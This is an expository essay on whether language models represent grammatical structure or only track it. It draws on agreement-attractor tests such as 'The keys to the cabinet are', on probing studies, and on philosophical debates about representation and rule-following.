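# Whether language models represent linguistic structure or only process it

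## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and computes how probable each possible next word is. In standard English, a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" can continue with "are" but not with "is", because the verb has to agree with "keys", four words back, rather than with the adjacent "cabinet". Current models handle sentences like this one well, but linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about why. The models may represent the grammatical structure of the sentence, or they may only process its words in a way that fits that structure. The disagreement depends partly on what "represent" means.

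Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" to explain how one might test a neural network for sensitivity to grammar. They call "cabinet" an agreement attractor, meaning a noun that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number (singular or plural). Psychologists already knew that people make agreement errors in such sentences. Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, had speakers complete sentence fragments and found that a plural noun just before the verb strongly affected how often they produced errors like "The cost of the improvements have not yet been estimated". Haskell, Thornton and MacDonald (2010) note that speakers make more errors after "the key to the cabinets" than after "the keys to the cabinet", so the example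 in Linzen et al. is the easier version for people.

To run the test on a model, an experimenter gives it the first five words and compares the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". One comparison proves little, because a model that always ranked "are" higher would pass. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) therefore pair the sentence with "The key to the cabinet" and count a success only when the model ranks the right verb higher both times. The attractor keeps a model from passing by simply making the verb agree with the nearest noun. Simple shortcuts are enough for most ordinary sentences. In experiments by Linzen and colleagues, a network that received only the common nouns of Wikipedia sentences, in order, still predicted the verb's number correctly about 96% of the time.

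When models pass such tests, researchers often report that they represent syntax. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) write that "LMs do represent hierarchical structure". They base this claim partly on behavioural tests, but more on studies of what happens inside the models. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, "explicitly represent the syntactic structures long theorized by linguists".

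The claim that a language model represents a sentence's structure can mean several things. It may mean that the model gives the right verb form a higher probability, even when a noun of the wrong number comes between the subject and the verb. It may mean that an investigator can work out which noun is the subject from the model's internal numbers. It may mean that those numbers have parts and relations that match the parts and relations of the sentence. Or it may mean that some internal state is about the sentence's structure, so that for "The keys to the cabinet are here" the state would be correct if it marked "keys" as the subject and mistaken if it marked "cabinet". Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, observe that people in machine learning often use "representation" loosely, for any pattern of activation that correlates with a feature of the input or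 mediates between layers, whereas philosophers and cognitive scientists usually demand more.

There is some doubt even about how well language models follow grammar. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) says it is now "almost taken for granted" that models produce grammatical text, but they struggle with agreement in complex constructions that people also find hard. The paper suggests that models may rely on a collection of narrower patterns rather than one general rule.

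### Two ways of drawing a sentence

Syntactic structure is the way the words of a sentence group into phrases and depend on one another. Linguists have two common ways of drawing it. One shows the phrases. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure as identifying the noun phrases, verb phrases and prepositional phrases of a sentence and arranging them in a hierarchical tree. For the example, the tree looks like this:

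```
sentence
├── noun phrase (the subject)
│   ├── noun phrase: The keys
│   └── prepositional phrase
│       ├── preposition: to
│       └── noun phrase: the cabinet
└── verb phrase
    ├── verb: are
    └── prepositional phrase
        ├── preposition: on
        └── noun phrase: the table
```

"The keys to the cabinet" forms a unit in this tree, but "the cabinet are" does not, even though its words are adjacent. Bock and Miller state the agreement rule in terms of such a tree: the verb agrees with the highest noun phrase that precedes it in its clause, which is the one directly below the sentence node. "The cabinet" is two levels further down, inside the subject, so it does not determine the verb's number. The subject phrase counts as plural because its main noun, called its head, is "keys".

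The other kind of drawing leaves out the phrases and links word to word. Each link joins a head to a child that depends on it, and one word, the root, depends on nothing:

```
are
├── keys (subject)
│   ├── The
│   └── to
│       └── cabinet
│           └── the
└── on
    └── table
        └── the
```

A word's depth in this tree is the number of links between it and the root, so "keys" has a depth of one and "cabinet" a depth of three. In the word order, however, "cabinet" is next to the verb and "keys" is four places away. Schemes for drawing dependencies differ over details, such as which word to put at the root when the verb is a form of "to be", but they agree that "keys" is the subject.

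Word order alone is a poor guide to either tree. Linzen and colleagues compare "The toys of the boy" with "The toys that the boy", which have the same nouns in the same order. The next verb agrees with "toys" after the first string ("The toys of the boy are") and with "boy" after the second ("The toys that the boy likes"), because "that" opens a new clause with its own subject. Looking back a fixed number of words doesn't reliably find the subject either, since a speaker can always put more material between subject and verb. In one of their examples, ten words ("on the far right that's quite old and run down") separate the subject "building" from its verb "is".

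### Vehicle and content

A representation is something that stands for, or is about, something else. Martínez (2025), in the encyclopedia article *Mental Representation*, calls what a representation stands for its content and whatever bears that content its vehicle. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and helps to produce behaviour.

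When someone writes "cabinet" on a shopping list, the vehicle is a line of ink, perhaps blue and two centimetres long. The content is a piece of furniture, which is neither. A road sign that reads "Oxford 12 miles" is a vehicle made of painted metal, and its content is that Oxford is twelve miles away. If someone moves the sign five miles down the road, the metal and paint don't change, but the sign is now wrong. It can be right or wrong only because it has a content.

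The same distinction applies to minds. In an example from Martínez, a person sees a cab approaching and steps out of its way. The vehicle of the representation is some state of the person's brain, and the content is that a cab is approaching. Contents can also be smaller than a state of affairs. The concept of a dog, for example, has dogs as its content and is not true or false by itself. Tree rings are a less clear case. They can stand for the years that the tree lived, and their count can mislead because severe droughts or fires may leave too few of them. But only onlookers read the rings, and nothing in the tree does, so Martínez finds it awkward to call them representations at all.

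A vehicle need not share the properties of its content, and the philosopher Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warns against inferring the properties of either from the other. Hardly anyone makes this mistake with colour or size, such as by supposing that the word "red" must be printed in red. The mistake is easier to make with structure, but a vehicle with one structure can represent something with a different structure, or with none. In a language model, the candidate vehicles are lists of numbers, and the dispute is about what content they have, if any.

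### How a language model works

Engineers used to write grammar into their programs by hand. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes two such systems from the early 1970s. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU parsed English sentences and turned them into commands for a simulated world of toy blocks, and LUNAR used explicit grammatical rules to analyse questions about moon rocks from Apollo 11. Such systems took a lot of work to build and often failed on wording their makers had not foreseen.

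Developers don't write a grammar into a modern language model. They choose a training goal and the general layout of a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetical units joined by adjustable numerical weights. Nearly all current models share a layout called the transformer, which processes the running example as follows.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. "The keys to the cabinet" becomes five tokens. Rarer words may split in odd places. For example, GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, receives "linguistics" as "ling", "u" and "istics". The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. At this point the vector for "keys" is the same in every sentence.

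The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every vector based on the surrounding text. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes for a token at a given layer. Yao and colleagues study a small model, pythia-1b, which has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers each. Five tokens therefore produce more than 160,000 numbers across all the layers, none of which has a label such as "plural" or "subject".

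Within a layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from one token to another. For each token, an attention head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then adds together information from their vectors in proportion to those weights. Pythia-1b has eight heads in each layer, while GPT-3 has 9,216 in all. During training, different heads can specialise in different relations between words. Each layer also contains neurons, which work on one token's vector at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result.

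After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the example the last token is "cabinet", so its vector must contain whatever favours "are" over "is", even though the verb agrees with "keys". According to Yao and colleagues, the smallest adequate mechanism would have to register the subject's number, carry it to the position where the prediction takes place, and favour the matching verb form there. To write a longer text, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the end and runs the computation again.

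The weights come from training. At first the model predicts no better than chance. Training takes stretches of text from an enormous collection, compares the model's prediction at each point with the word that actually follows, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error in that context. If the text has "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and the model gave "are" a low probability, the change raises it. The text does not label its subjects, but models still learn agreement early. After 512 of 143,000 training steps, the models that Yao and colleagues followed still favoured singular verbs whatever the subject was, but by step 2,000 pythia-1b was right on 99% of the test pairs.

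Companies train a model further before releasing it as a chatbot. According to Millière and Buckner, they first train it on examples of questions and good answers, then on responses that people have ranked, to make it more helpful and honest. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Agreement does not depend on any of this, since pythia-1b has had only the initial training.

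A model's evidence about agreement is which words occur together. "Dog" occurs with "is" and "barks", and "dogs" with "are" and "bark". *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (Studdiford and Misra, 2026) describes two interpretations of this fact. Some researchers infer that models depend on particular words that appear often in their training data and learn no abstract rule. Others hold that abstractions can develop from many particular cases. Futrell and Mahowald argue that a system trained on strings of words need not represent only strings, just as people learn language from sounds but do not represent only sounds. If they are right, facts about training cannot decide between the two views, and researchers have to study the trained model to find out what it has learned.

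### The two questions

A model tracks syntax if its predictions vary with the syntactic structure of sentences as grammar requires. For example, it favours "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and "is" after "The key to the cabinets". Does such a model also represent syntax? If so, some activation inside it has syntactic content, such as that "keys" is the subject, and this content could be false. If not, the model's processing conforms to English grammar, but nothing in the model is about grammar.

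Another question is whether tracking syntax, or representing it, amounts to representing what sentences mean. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is about keys and a table, not nouns and verbs, and a sentence's grammar can be independent of what it describes. Bock and Miller mention "trousers", which names a single garment but takes a plural verb. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense. A model state that marks "keys" as a plural subject would be about a word, unlike a state that represents some keys as being on a table, which would be about the world.

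## Having a structure and representing a structure

A linguist can draw the sentence "The dog chased the cat" as a labelled tree, with "the dog" as one phrase and "chased the cat" as another. The relations among the drawing's parts match the relations among the sentence's phrases. The drawing also represents those phrases, so it would be wrong if it grouped "dog chased" as a phrase.

Suppose the linguist numbers a thousand such trees in random order, and this one gets 417. The linguist can write "417" next to a sentence instead of drawing the tree. The number represents the same structure as the drawing, and it would be wrong next to "The cat slept". But no part of the number stands for the subject or the verb phrase, and 418 may belong to a completely different tree. To find the subject, a reader has to look the number up in the list.

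The sentence "The dog chased the cat" has a subject and a verb phrase, but it doesn't represent that structure, because it is about two animals. It would be false if the dog had only chased a squirrel, but a linguist's mistake about its phrases would not make it false. A fire alarm light can represent a fire without having phrases or anything like them, since it can only be on or off.

| Vehicle | Has parts that match a sentence's phrases | Is about a sentence's phrases |
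| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled tree for "The dog chased the cat" | Yes | Yes |
| The number 417, as a code for that tree | No | Yes |
| The sentence "The dog chased the cat" | Yes | No |
| A fire alarm light | No | No |

Some sentences are about syntax. "The subject of the sentence is 'the dog'" is a metalinguistic representation, meaning that it is about expressions and their linguistic properties. It has one syntactic structure and represents another. Its own subject is "the subject of the sentence" and its verb is "is", while the sentence it describes has the subject "the dog" and the verb "chased".

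### Two mistaken inferences

The way a vehicle's parts fit together does not show what the vehicle is about. The sentence "The dog chased the cat" matches its own syntactic tree perfectly, but it is about a dog and a cat. Similarly, a researcher might measure a model's activations for "The keys to the cabinet are" and find that they match the sentence's tree, with "keys" close to "are" and "cabinet" further away. This match would not show that the activations are about the tree.

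Philosophers of science have a more general reason for caution. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, points out that hardly anyone thinks similarity is enough for representation, because representation, unlike similarity, has a direction. Lisbon resembles a map of Lisbon as much as the map resembles Lisbon, but the city doesn't represent the map. Most philosophers who think similarity is necessary therefore add another condition, such as that a user intends the map to stand for the city.

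Some features of a vehicle may also stand for nothing. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, call these surplus structure. A Newtonian model of Mercury's orbit puts the Sun at rest in space, but an astronomer can use the model without believing it is. Language models seem to have many such features. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 attention heads in each, and Ruyant notes that such numbers concern performance and don't correspond to anything in the world.

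People also make the opposite mistake of inferring a vehicle's structure from its content. They may suppose that a state about a tree must be tree-shaped, or that a network with no tree inside it cannot represent one. The number 417 is a counterexample to both. Ladyman and Nefdt say it is widely agreed that a scientific model can represent something without being isomorphic to it, meaning without a one-to-one match that preserves every relation. Their example is that physicists can represent the flow of a liquid with either a continuous or a discrete model. They use it to answer the worry that neural networks compute with continuous quantities, while linguists have traditionally described language in discrete units.

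A model may have states about syntax even if a researcher looks for a tree among its activations and finds none. Finding a state that marks "keys" as the subject also does not show that the activations contain the rest of the tree. Structure may still be relevant to content. Some theories hold that a state gets its content partly through a structural correspondence with what it represents, but they require more than the correspondence alone.

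### Four things "the model represents syntax" can mean

Someone who says this may mean only that the model's states are arranged in a certain way. In the dependency tree for the running example, "keys" is one link away from "are" and "cabinet" is three. If the activations for "keys" and "are" were correspondingly closer together than those for "cabinet" and "are", they would have the arrangement of a parse (an analysis of a sentence's syntactic structure). A researcher could establish this by measuring distances, without taking a view on what the activations represent.

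The claim may instead be that the model represents syntax, meaning that some of its states are about syntax and don't merely track it. An activation could represent that "keys" is the subject of a sentence without resembling a syntax tree.

A model's states might also be about the world and have a syntax of their own, as English sentences do. A state that represents some keys as being on a table could have one part for the keys, one for the table and one for the relation "on". Swapping the first two parts would produce a state about a table on some keys. Philosophers who think that people have such states call them a language of thought. None of these states would be about nouns or subjects. A model could have them only if it represents the world, which is in doubt. Williams (2025) observes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*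 that many models have no direct contact with anything except text, and that it is therefore uncertain whether they can represent anything and, if they can, what.

Finally, the claim may be about how scientists use the whole model. Medical researchers use mice as models of the human body, although nothing in a mouse is about humans. In the same way, linguists could use a language model to represent English even if none of its activations were about syntax.

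More than one of these claims may be true of the same network. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that researchers should not look for a single vehicle of representation in a neural network, or a single format in which its vehicles are structured, because there may be several of each. One part of a network could then resemble a parse while another worked more like a code number.

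Manning and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words. They found that, in part of the space of BERT's activations, the distances between words match the distances in trees that linguists have drawn. Ruyant comments that this seems to indicate that such models represent the linguistic structure of the sentences they process. But Manning and colleagues measured only how the words are arranged in that space. Ruyant adds that a similarity of this kind gives only *potential* representation, which becomes actual when someone or something exploits it. This leaves open whether the model itself exploits the arrangement or only the researchers do.

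### Trivially true and trivially false

The philosopher Tommi Buder-Gröndahl thinks this unclarity is a serious problem for research on language models. In *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Buder-Gröndahl describes probing as the most prominent method in the field. Probing maps a model's activations to linguistic labels that researchers have chosen in advance. Experimental papers regularly conclude that the models represent linguistic structures internally, but Buder-Gröndahl objects that it is unclear what this conclusion means. Some readings of "linguistic representation" make the conclusion trivially true and others make it trivially false, and in either case no experiment was needed to establish that.

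The claim that a system represents a sentence's syntax can become trivially true if it means only that someone can work out the syntax from the system's state. By that standard, a text file containing "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" represents syntax, because a linguist or a parsing program can work out the syntax tree from the words. So does any language model whose activations preserve the words and their order.

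The claim that a language model represents linguistic structure is trivially false if the model must contain a linguist's tree, with nodes and labels such as "noun phrase", because a transformer's activations are unlabelled lists of numbers. It would also be pointless to require the model to know grammar as a linguistics student does, by learning the term "subject" and deliberately applying it to each sentence. A small model like pythia-1b can get agreement right without doing this.

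Buder-Gröndahl argues that the claim is informative only on a reading somewhere between these extremes, and that finding one is harder than people expected. One proposal is to count only structure that is easy to read off the activations. That would rule out the text file, since working out a tree from bare words takes a lot of grammatical knowledge. But "easy" needs a definition, and a strict one would also rule out code numbers, even though "417" represents a tree, because nobody can read the subject off the number without the linguist's list.

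Another proposal is to require the activations to be about syntax. This is closer to what "represent" ordinarily means, but it is not informative until someone explains what makes a list of numbers about anything. A person can stipulate that the number 417 stands for a certain syntax tree, but nobody stipulated what a model's activations stand for.

Using a probe with labels fixed in advance also limits the results to those labels. One linguist may draw a sentence as nested phrases and another as links between words, and researchers have looked for both kinds of structure in language models. If they can recover both from the same activations, the model may represent both, just one from which the other follows, or something that fits neither exactly.

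Buder-Gröndahl links the problem to older debates about linguistic representation in cognitive science, linguistics and the philosophy of language. Michael Devitt and Noam Chomsky, for example, disagree about whether human speakers represent the rules of their grammar. If it is unclear what it means for people to represent these rules, researchers cannot simply apply the notion from linguistics to language models.

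### Language models as scientific models

The claim that scientists can use a language model as a model of a language avoids some of these difficulties, because it depends on what makes one thing a model of another, not on what any activation is about.

Ruyant compares language models with city maps, and concludes that norms of appropriate use determine what a map represents. Resemblance doesn't determine it, because an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. The user's intention doesn't either. A tourist who tries to find the way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, which would be impossible if it represented whatever its user intended. Norms of use also determine what scientific models represent. The Lotka–Volterra equations, for instance, represent predators and their prey because scientists accept this as an appropriate use of them.

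Ruyant then argues that a language model does not represent the structure of a natural language. Its training text is not a neutral sample, since developers remove insults and sexual content and favour pages that resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia. The trained model also contains a lot besides language. It can list the planets of the solar system and supply a sentence for memorising them, although a speaker can use the word "planet" correctly without knowing either. Further training turns it into a helpful assistant, which probably makes it less like a general model of the language. Ruyant accepts that parts of the model may resemble the structure of a language, but people do not rely on this resemblance when they use a chatbot.

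On this view, a language model represents "a certain class of appropriate linguistic production", and its makers decide what counts as appropriate. If a user types "Venus is a" and the model produces "planet", the output represents the English word, not a kind of astronomical object. Ruyant argues this because many tokens are only pieces of words, which don't stand for anything in the world, because the training data are texts, and because the makers themselves call the product a model of language. A conversation with a chatbot is then a kind of fiction, in which the program helps the user imagine how such a conversation might go.

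Ladyman and Nefdt reach a more favourable conclusion about language models in science. They argue that these models can capture the *modal structure* of language, which means facts about what is possible or probable and what would happen if things were different, including causes, laws and statistical patterns. A model can capture some of this structure without containing the mechanism that produces it. Kepler's model of the solar system describes how the planets move but not the forces that move them. It still implies that Venus, seen from Earth, goes through a full set of phases like the Moon, because it correctly places Venus's orbit inside the Earth's.

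Ladyman and Nefdt's evidence is mostly about what language models predict. They cite a network that Linzen and colleagues trained to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural. It was still right 82% of the time with four attractors between the subject and the verb. They also cite Wilcox and colleagues (2018), who studied questions such as "Who did Linda say Vinesh met?" English leaves a gap after "met" because "who" has already supplied the person. The networks gave a lower probability to words that wrongly filled such a gap. Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested a small version of GPT-2 on altered forms of English, some of them unlike any human language, and concluded that it struggled with the unnatural ones. This result bears most directly on modal structure because it concerns which languages are possible for humans. Good predictions about ordinary sentences could come from patterns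 in a particular collection of text, which is why one critic, Veres, prefers the name "corpus model". Ladyman and Nefdt reply that the patterns in a large collection of text cannot be completely independent of the patterns in the language.

Many linguists would say that this misses the point of their subject. Dupre, whose objection Ladyman and Nefdt discuss, takes linguistics to be about competence, the internal system that enables a person to use language. Text is a product of performance, which also depends on memory, communicative goals and slips. A grammar may allow a sentence to repeat "very" endlessly, for example, but no one could finish saying it. Millière notes that critics have used this distinction to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistic theory. Ladyman and Nefdt concede that predicting the next word is unlikely to reveal the mechanisms behind human language. But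 they argue that performance can reveal something about competence, since otherwise most of computational linguistics would be irrelevant too. They suggest that language models may lie somewhere between Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the solar system and Kepler's.

The disagreement with Ruyant is partly about which users matter. Ruyant writes about how people use chatbots now, and allows that scientists might use language models to learn about the structure of natural languages, although this is not the models' main function. If norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents, a community of linguists could presumably adopt language models as models of English, as biologists adopted the Lotka–Volterra equations. Futrell (2026) gives one reason they might want to, which is that language models are the only known artificial systems that can process natural language well enough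 for nontrivial interactions with people.

Ruyant has another objection, which applies to scientists as well. Anyone who uses one thing as a model of another should be able to specify in which respects the two are similar. Engineers who study a scale model of San Francisco Bay may not know the exact laws that govern its water, but they know that the water's flow is supposed to match the flow in the real bay. Nobody can fully specify which of a language model's billions of numbers are supposed to match which aspects of a language. An example from Ladyman and Nefdt works as a reply. Thermometers became precise and fairly reliable decades before scientists had a successful theory of temperature, so people could measure temperature well without knowing exactly what it was.

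This reply works best when linguists use a model only for its predictions. They can then specify how it should resemble English, for example by preferring "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and check whether it does. The reply works less well when they treat the model's internal workings as a model of grammar, because they then need to know which parts correspond to what. Ruyant's point about assistants also matters less for the models that linguists often study. Pythia-1b, for instance, is not a chatbot, although it learned from a selected collection of text that contains facts as well as grammar.

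## Rules that are followed without being represented

English-speaking children learn to say "The keys are here" long before they learn the word "subject", and many adults follow the agreement rule but could not state it accurately. Speakers may represent the rule unconsciously and use this representation when they speak. Or their brains may work in a way that produces the right verb form without representing the rule. Either explanation could also apply to a language model such as pythia-1b. Philosophers drew most of the relevant distinctions while arguing about human speakers, before such models existed.

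### The thesis that speakers represent their grammar

Michael Devitt, in a chapter of Barber's collection *Epistemology of Language* (2003), calls the view that speakers represent the rules of their language the "Representational Thesis". On this view, a speaker has an unconscious, belief-like attitude towards the rules, and a special part of the mind, the language faculty, contains representations of them. Devitt finds the thesis in the work of Noam Chomsky, who founded generative grammar, the attempt to state explicit rules that determine every possible sentence of a language. Chomsky wrote that knowing a language involves "internal representation of a generative procedure", and suggested the verb "cognize" for anyone who objected to "know".

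If the thesis is true, a linguist who works out a grammar of English is stating what English speakers already know unconsciously. The thesis would also explain how speakers can tell at once that "The keys to the cabinet is here" is wrong. They would derive the judgement from the rules, as a student might from a textbook.

One argument is that linguists have good evidence for their grammars, and a grammar describes rules in speakers' minds, so linguists have good evidence that those rules are in speakers' minds. Devitt objects that a grammar may simply describe sentences, and that further evidence is needed to show that it also describes the minds of the people who produce them.

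Several writers deny that Chomsky ever held the Representational Thesis. Devitt argued against the thesis in *Ignorance of Language* (2006), and Collins (2006) replied in a review that Chomsky never took linguistic theory to be about psychological processing. Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'*, adds that Devitt uses "representation" to mean something that is about something else, as a portrait is about its sitter, and that Chomsky has explicitly rejected this sense. Smith (2006), in *Why We Still Need Knowledge of Language*, points out that Chomsky distinguishes knowing a rule from knowing that it is a rule. For Smith, a linguist's grammar is a model of what speakers know, and speakers need not hold that knowledge in the same form.

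Devitt allows that this reading of Chomsky, on which the mind represents the rules of language, may be mistaken. The alternative in Devitt's chapter is that the mind embodies the rules without representing them, as a simple mechanical calculator embodies the rules of arithmetic. A system that only embodies a rule carries it out, but none of its states represents it. Whatever Chomsky believed, a speaker or a language model could either represent the rules or only embody them.

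### Devitt's three distinctions

Devitt begins by separating a competence from its outputs. A blacksmith's horseshoes are made of iron and have holes for nails. The blacksmith's skill is a state of mind and body, and a theory of it would look nothing like a theory of horseshoes. Devitt argues that sentences and the ability to produce them are likewise separate subjects, so a grammar could be true of English sentences whatever happens in the heads of English speakers. A theory of horseshoes would also ignore botched ones and include those nobody has made yet. So the fact that linguists ignore slips of the tongue and include sentences nobody has spoken doesn't show that they are studying the underlying ability.

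Smith rejects the comparison because someone who has never heard of blacksmiths can still describe a horseshoe, but someone who does not know a language hears its sentences only as noise. The structure of a sentence is not in its sound. "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please" have almost the same words in the same order, but John receives the pleasure in the first and gives it in the second. Smith concludes that studying sentences means studying the minds that assign structure to sounds.

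Devitt answers that a theory need not be about whatever its subject depends on. Biology is not about physics just because biological facts depend on physical ones. Even if Smith is right that linguistics is part of psychology, it doesn't follow that speakers represent rules, since their minds could assign structure to sounds using rules that are embodied but not represented.

Devitt also distinguishes structure rules from processing rules. A structure rule defines which outputs are well formed, while a processing rule governs how a system produces outputs or handles inputs. In chess, "a bishop moves only diagonally" is a structure rule, because a move that breaks it is not a chess move. A player may or may not think of this rule when choosing a move, and an experienced player probably doesn't reason from "this is a bishop" to "this moves diagonally".

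Devitt imagines a machine that does formal logic. Logic has formation rules, which define which strings of symbols are formulas. For example, if P and Q are formulas, then so is "(P and Q)". It also has transformation rules for getting from one formula to another, such as from "(P and Q)" to "P". The machine takes in formulas and applies only the transformation rules. Everything it produces obeys the formation rules, but the machine never uses those rules, and an engineer who looked for them in its workings would not find them.

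Honeybees are Devitt's biological example. A bee that returns from a distant food source performs a waggle dance on the vertical honeycomb. The angle between its waggling run and the vertical equals the angle between the directions of the food and the sun. If the food is 40 degrees to the right of the sun, the bee waggles 40 degrees to the right of straight up. Biologists worked out this structure rule decades ago, but when Devitt wrote they still did not know how a bee follows it. Devitt doubts that the bee calculates with the rule as biologists state it, since the bee may be unable to represent the angles or the spot on the horizon below the sun.

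Smith replies that the idea of a dance language is controversial, and cites research by Adrian Wenner suggesting that bees find food by smell. In *Linguistic Luck* (2023), Devitt still lists bees among the animals to which scientists attribute systems of representation. The distinction doesn't depend on bees, because the logic machine also illustrates it.

Finally, Devitt distinguishes respecting a structure rule from having it among the processing rules. A system respects a structure rule if its outputs obey the rule, apart from occasional errors. The logic machine respects the formation rules without using them. Every competent speaker of English must respect its rules, since that is what competence in English is. Devitt calls this the minimal claim about the psychology of grammar. The claim is that "something-we-know-not-what" in the speaker respects the rules, and it leaves open how.

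A language model that prefers "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and "is" after "The key to the cabinet" respects the agreement rule in these sentences. If it does so in every test, it behaves as if it embodied the rule, but according to Devitt, this behavior alone does not show that it embodies the rule. Finding that the model, or a person, is sensitive to some syntactic property while processing a sentence would not help show this either. Devitt takes such findings as evidence that the sentence has the property, because competent speakers must somehow respect the rules of their language.

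*Psychosyntax* (Pereplyotchik, 2017) distinguishes four positions on how the mind relates to the rules of grammar. The mind may represent the rules and execute them, as a computer executes a program stored in its memory. It may represent them as data that another process consults. It may embody them in how it processes language, without representing them. Or its inputs and outputs may merely conform to them.

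### Representing a sentence without representing a rule

All four positions are about rules, which leaves open whether speakers represent the syntax of the particular sentences they hear. "A verb agrees with its subject" is a rule about English sentences in general, whereas "the subject of this sentence is the plural noun 'keys'" is a fact about one sentence. A mind or a network could represent the fact without representing the rule.

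A mechanical calculator represents numbers, but it follows the rule for carrying without representing it. When someone adds 7 and 5, the positions of its wheels stand for 7, then 5, then 12. These positions can be correct or incorrect, since a wheel can slip and show the wrong number. No part of the machine stands for the rule that a sum above nine carries a one into the next column, because the gears are built to carry the one themselves.

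Smith and Pereplyotchik both think that people follow the rules of grammar without representing them. Smith holds that the important representations are "not of rules but of the structures the rules determine", and agrees with Devitt that speakers probably do not have propositional knowledge of the rules (knowledge in the form of statements). Pereplyotchik argues that listeners build representations of the phrases in each sentence they hear, but describes the grammar itself as a set of embodied dispositions.

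Any system that follows rules has to follow some of them without representing them. If it had to look up a rule before doing anything, it would also have to look up a rule for looking up rules, and it would never get started. So it would not be surprising if a language model contained no statement of the rule that verbs agree with their subjects. That would not be a reason to doubt that the model represents "keys" as the subject, just as a calculator can represent 7 without containing a written rule for carrying.

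### Understanding speech without representing syntax

Devitt rejects this combination too. In *Ignorance of Language*, which Pereplyotchik quotes at length, Devitt suggests that people can understand speech with few or no metalinguistic representations. The sound of a word triggers a corresponding word in thought, because people in the community regularly use one to express the other. The structure of a sentence triggers a similar structure in thought. Someone who hears "The dog chased the cat" forms a thought about a dog and a cat, and this thought is itself built like a sentence. No state along the way needs to be about nouns or subjects. Devitt calls this processing "brute-causal" and compares it to simple association.

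Listeners treat adjectives differently from verbs, and an obvious objection is that they must first classify each word to do so. Devitt replies that whatever clue would let a listener classify a word as an adjective could trigger the right processing directly, making the label "adjective" unnecessary. In Devitt's words, "the processor responds to it as an adjective without representing it as one".

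The philosopher Georges Rey thinks speech perception cannot work like this. A brain can respond directly to physical properties of a sound, such as its pitch, but being a noun phrase is not a physical property. In a 2005 passage that Smith quotes, Rey argues that the only serious theory of how a brain can be sensitive to grammatical categories is that it computes with representations of them. Smith makes the same point against Devitt's minimal claim. If something in speakers respects the structure of "John is easy to please", there must be a mechanism that finds the structure, and it is hard to see how that mechanism could find it without representing it.

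Rey's position doesn't require noun phrases to exist, even in the mind. Adger (2021) reports in *What are Linguistic Representations?* that Rey compares them to Zeus and unicorns, which people represent even though they don't exist. Rey also points to vision science, which explains colour perception in terms of representations of colour, whether or not objects are really coloured.

The 2005 argument depends on the lack of a rival theory. A language model is sensitive to grammatical categories that nobody gave it, but it would be a rival only if its activations do not represent those categories, and whether they do is in dispute.

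Pereplyotchik tries to show why responding to each word as it comes isn't enough. When a billiard ball hits the cushion, the cushion responds only to that impact, regardless of what happened earlier in the game. But the right way to respond to an adjective depends on other words, which may be far away. In "The wall is red", a listener has to connect "red" with the wall. In "Red, she painted it!", the listener has to hold on to "red" until the rest of the sentence explains what it describes. The listener therefore has to store information about words and use it later.

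Listeners can also get the structure wrong. When they hear "Janet knows the student", they usually take "the student" to be the object of "knows". If the sentence continues with "is working", they have to reanalyse "the student" as the subject of "is". Pereplyotchik argues that the best explanation is that they first misrepresented the structure. Other sentences only require listeners to add to their analysis. After "These are the children who were only very rarely observed", they have to connect "observed" with "the children", which they had already recognised as a noun phrase. Experiments show slower responses around such points. Since the words are the same, Pereplyotchik concludes that listeners have changed how they classify them.

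Some early computer programs provide a practical test of doing without syntax, because they relied mostly on what words mean. Pereplyotchik reports Mitchell Marcus's criticism of this method. To answer questions about computer files, a program could find the verb and then look on either side of it for a suitable user and file. This worked for "Has file 123 been accessed by anyone in the last week?" but not for "Is the disk crash suspected to have damaged my files?" The program would look to the left of "suspected" for the thing that someone suspects and find "the disk crash", but the suspicion is that the crash damaged the files. Pronouns also caused problems. "It" can stand for the file in "When it was copied, file 123 disappeared", but not in "It disappeared when file 123 was copied". The difference comes from how the clauses fit together, not from word order, since "it" comes before "file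 123" in both sentences.

These cases are strong evidence against Devitt's comparison with simple association, but they are less decisive about whether the stored states represent syntax. A turnstile that unlocks after someone inserts a coin also depends on earlier events, yet few people would say that it represents coins. Pereplyotchik therefore requires that, to count as representations, the states must also be able to misrepresent the input, arise from very different inputs ("the boy" and "an angry ostrich" are both noun phrases), and work together with other such states.

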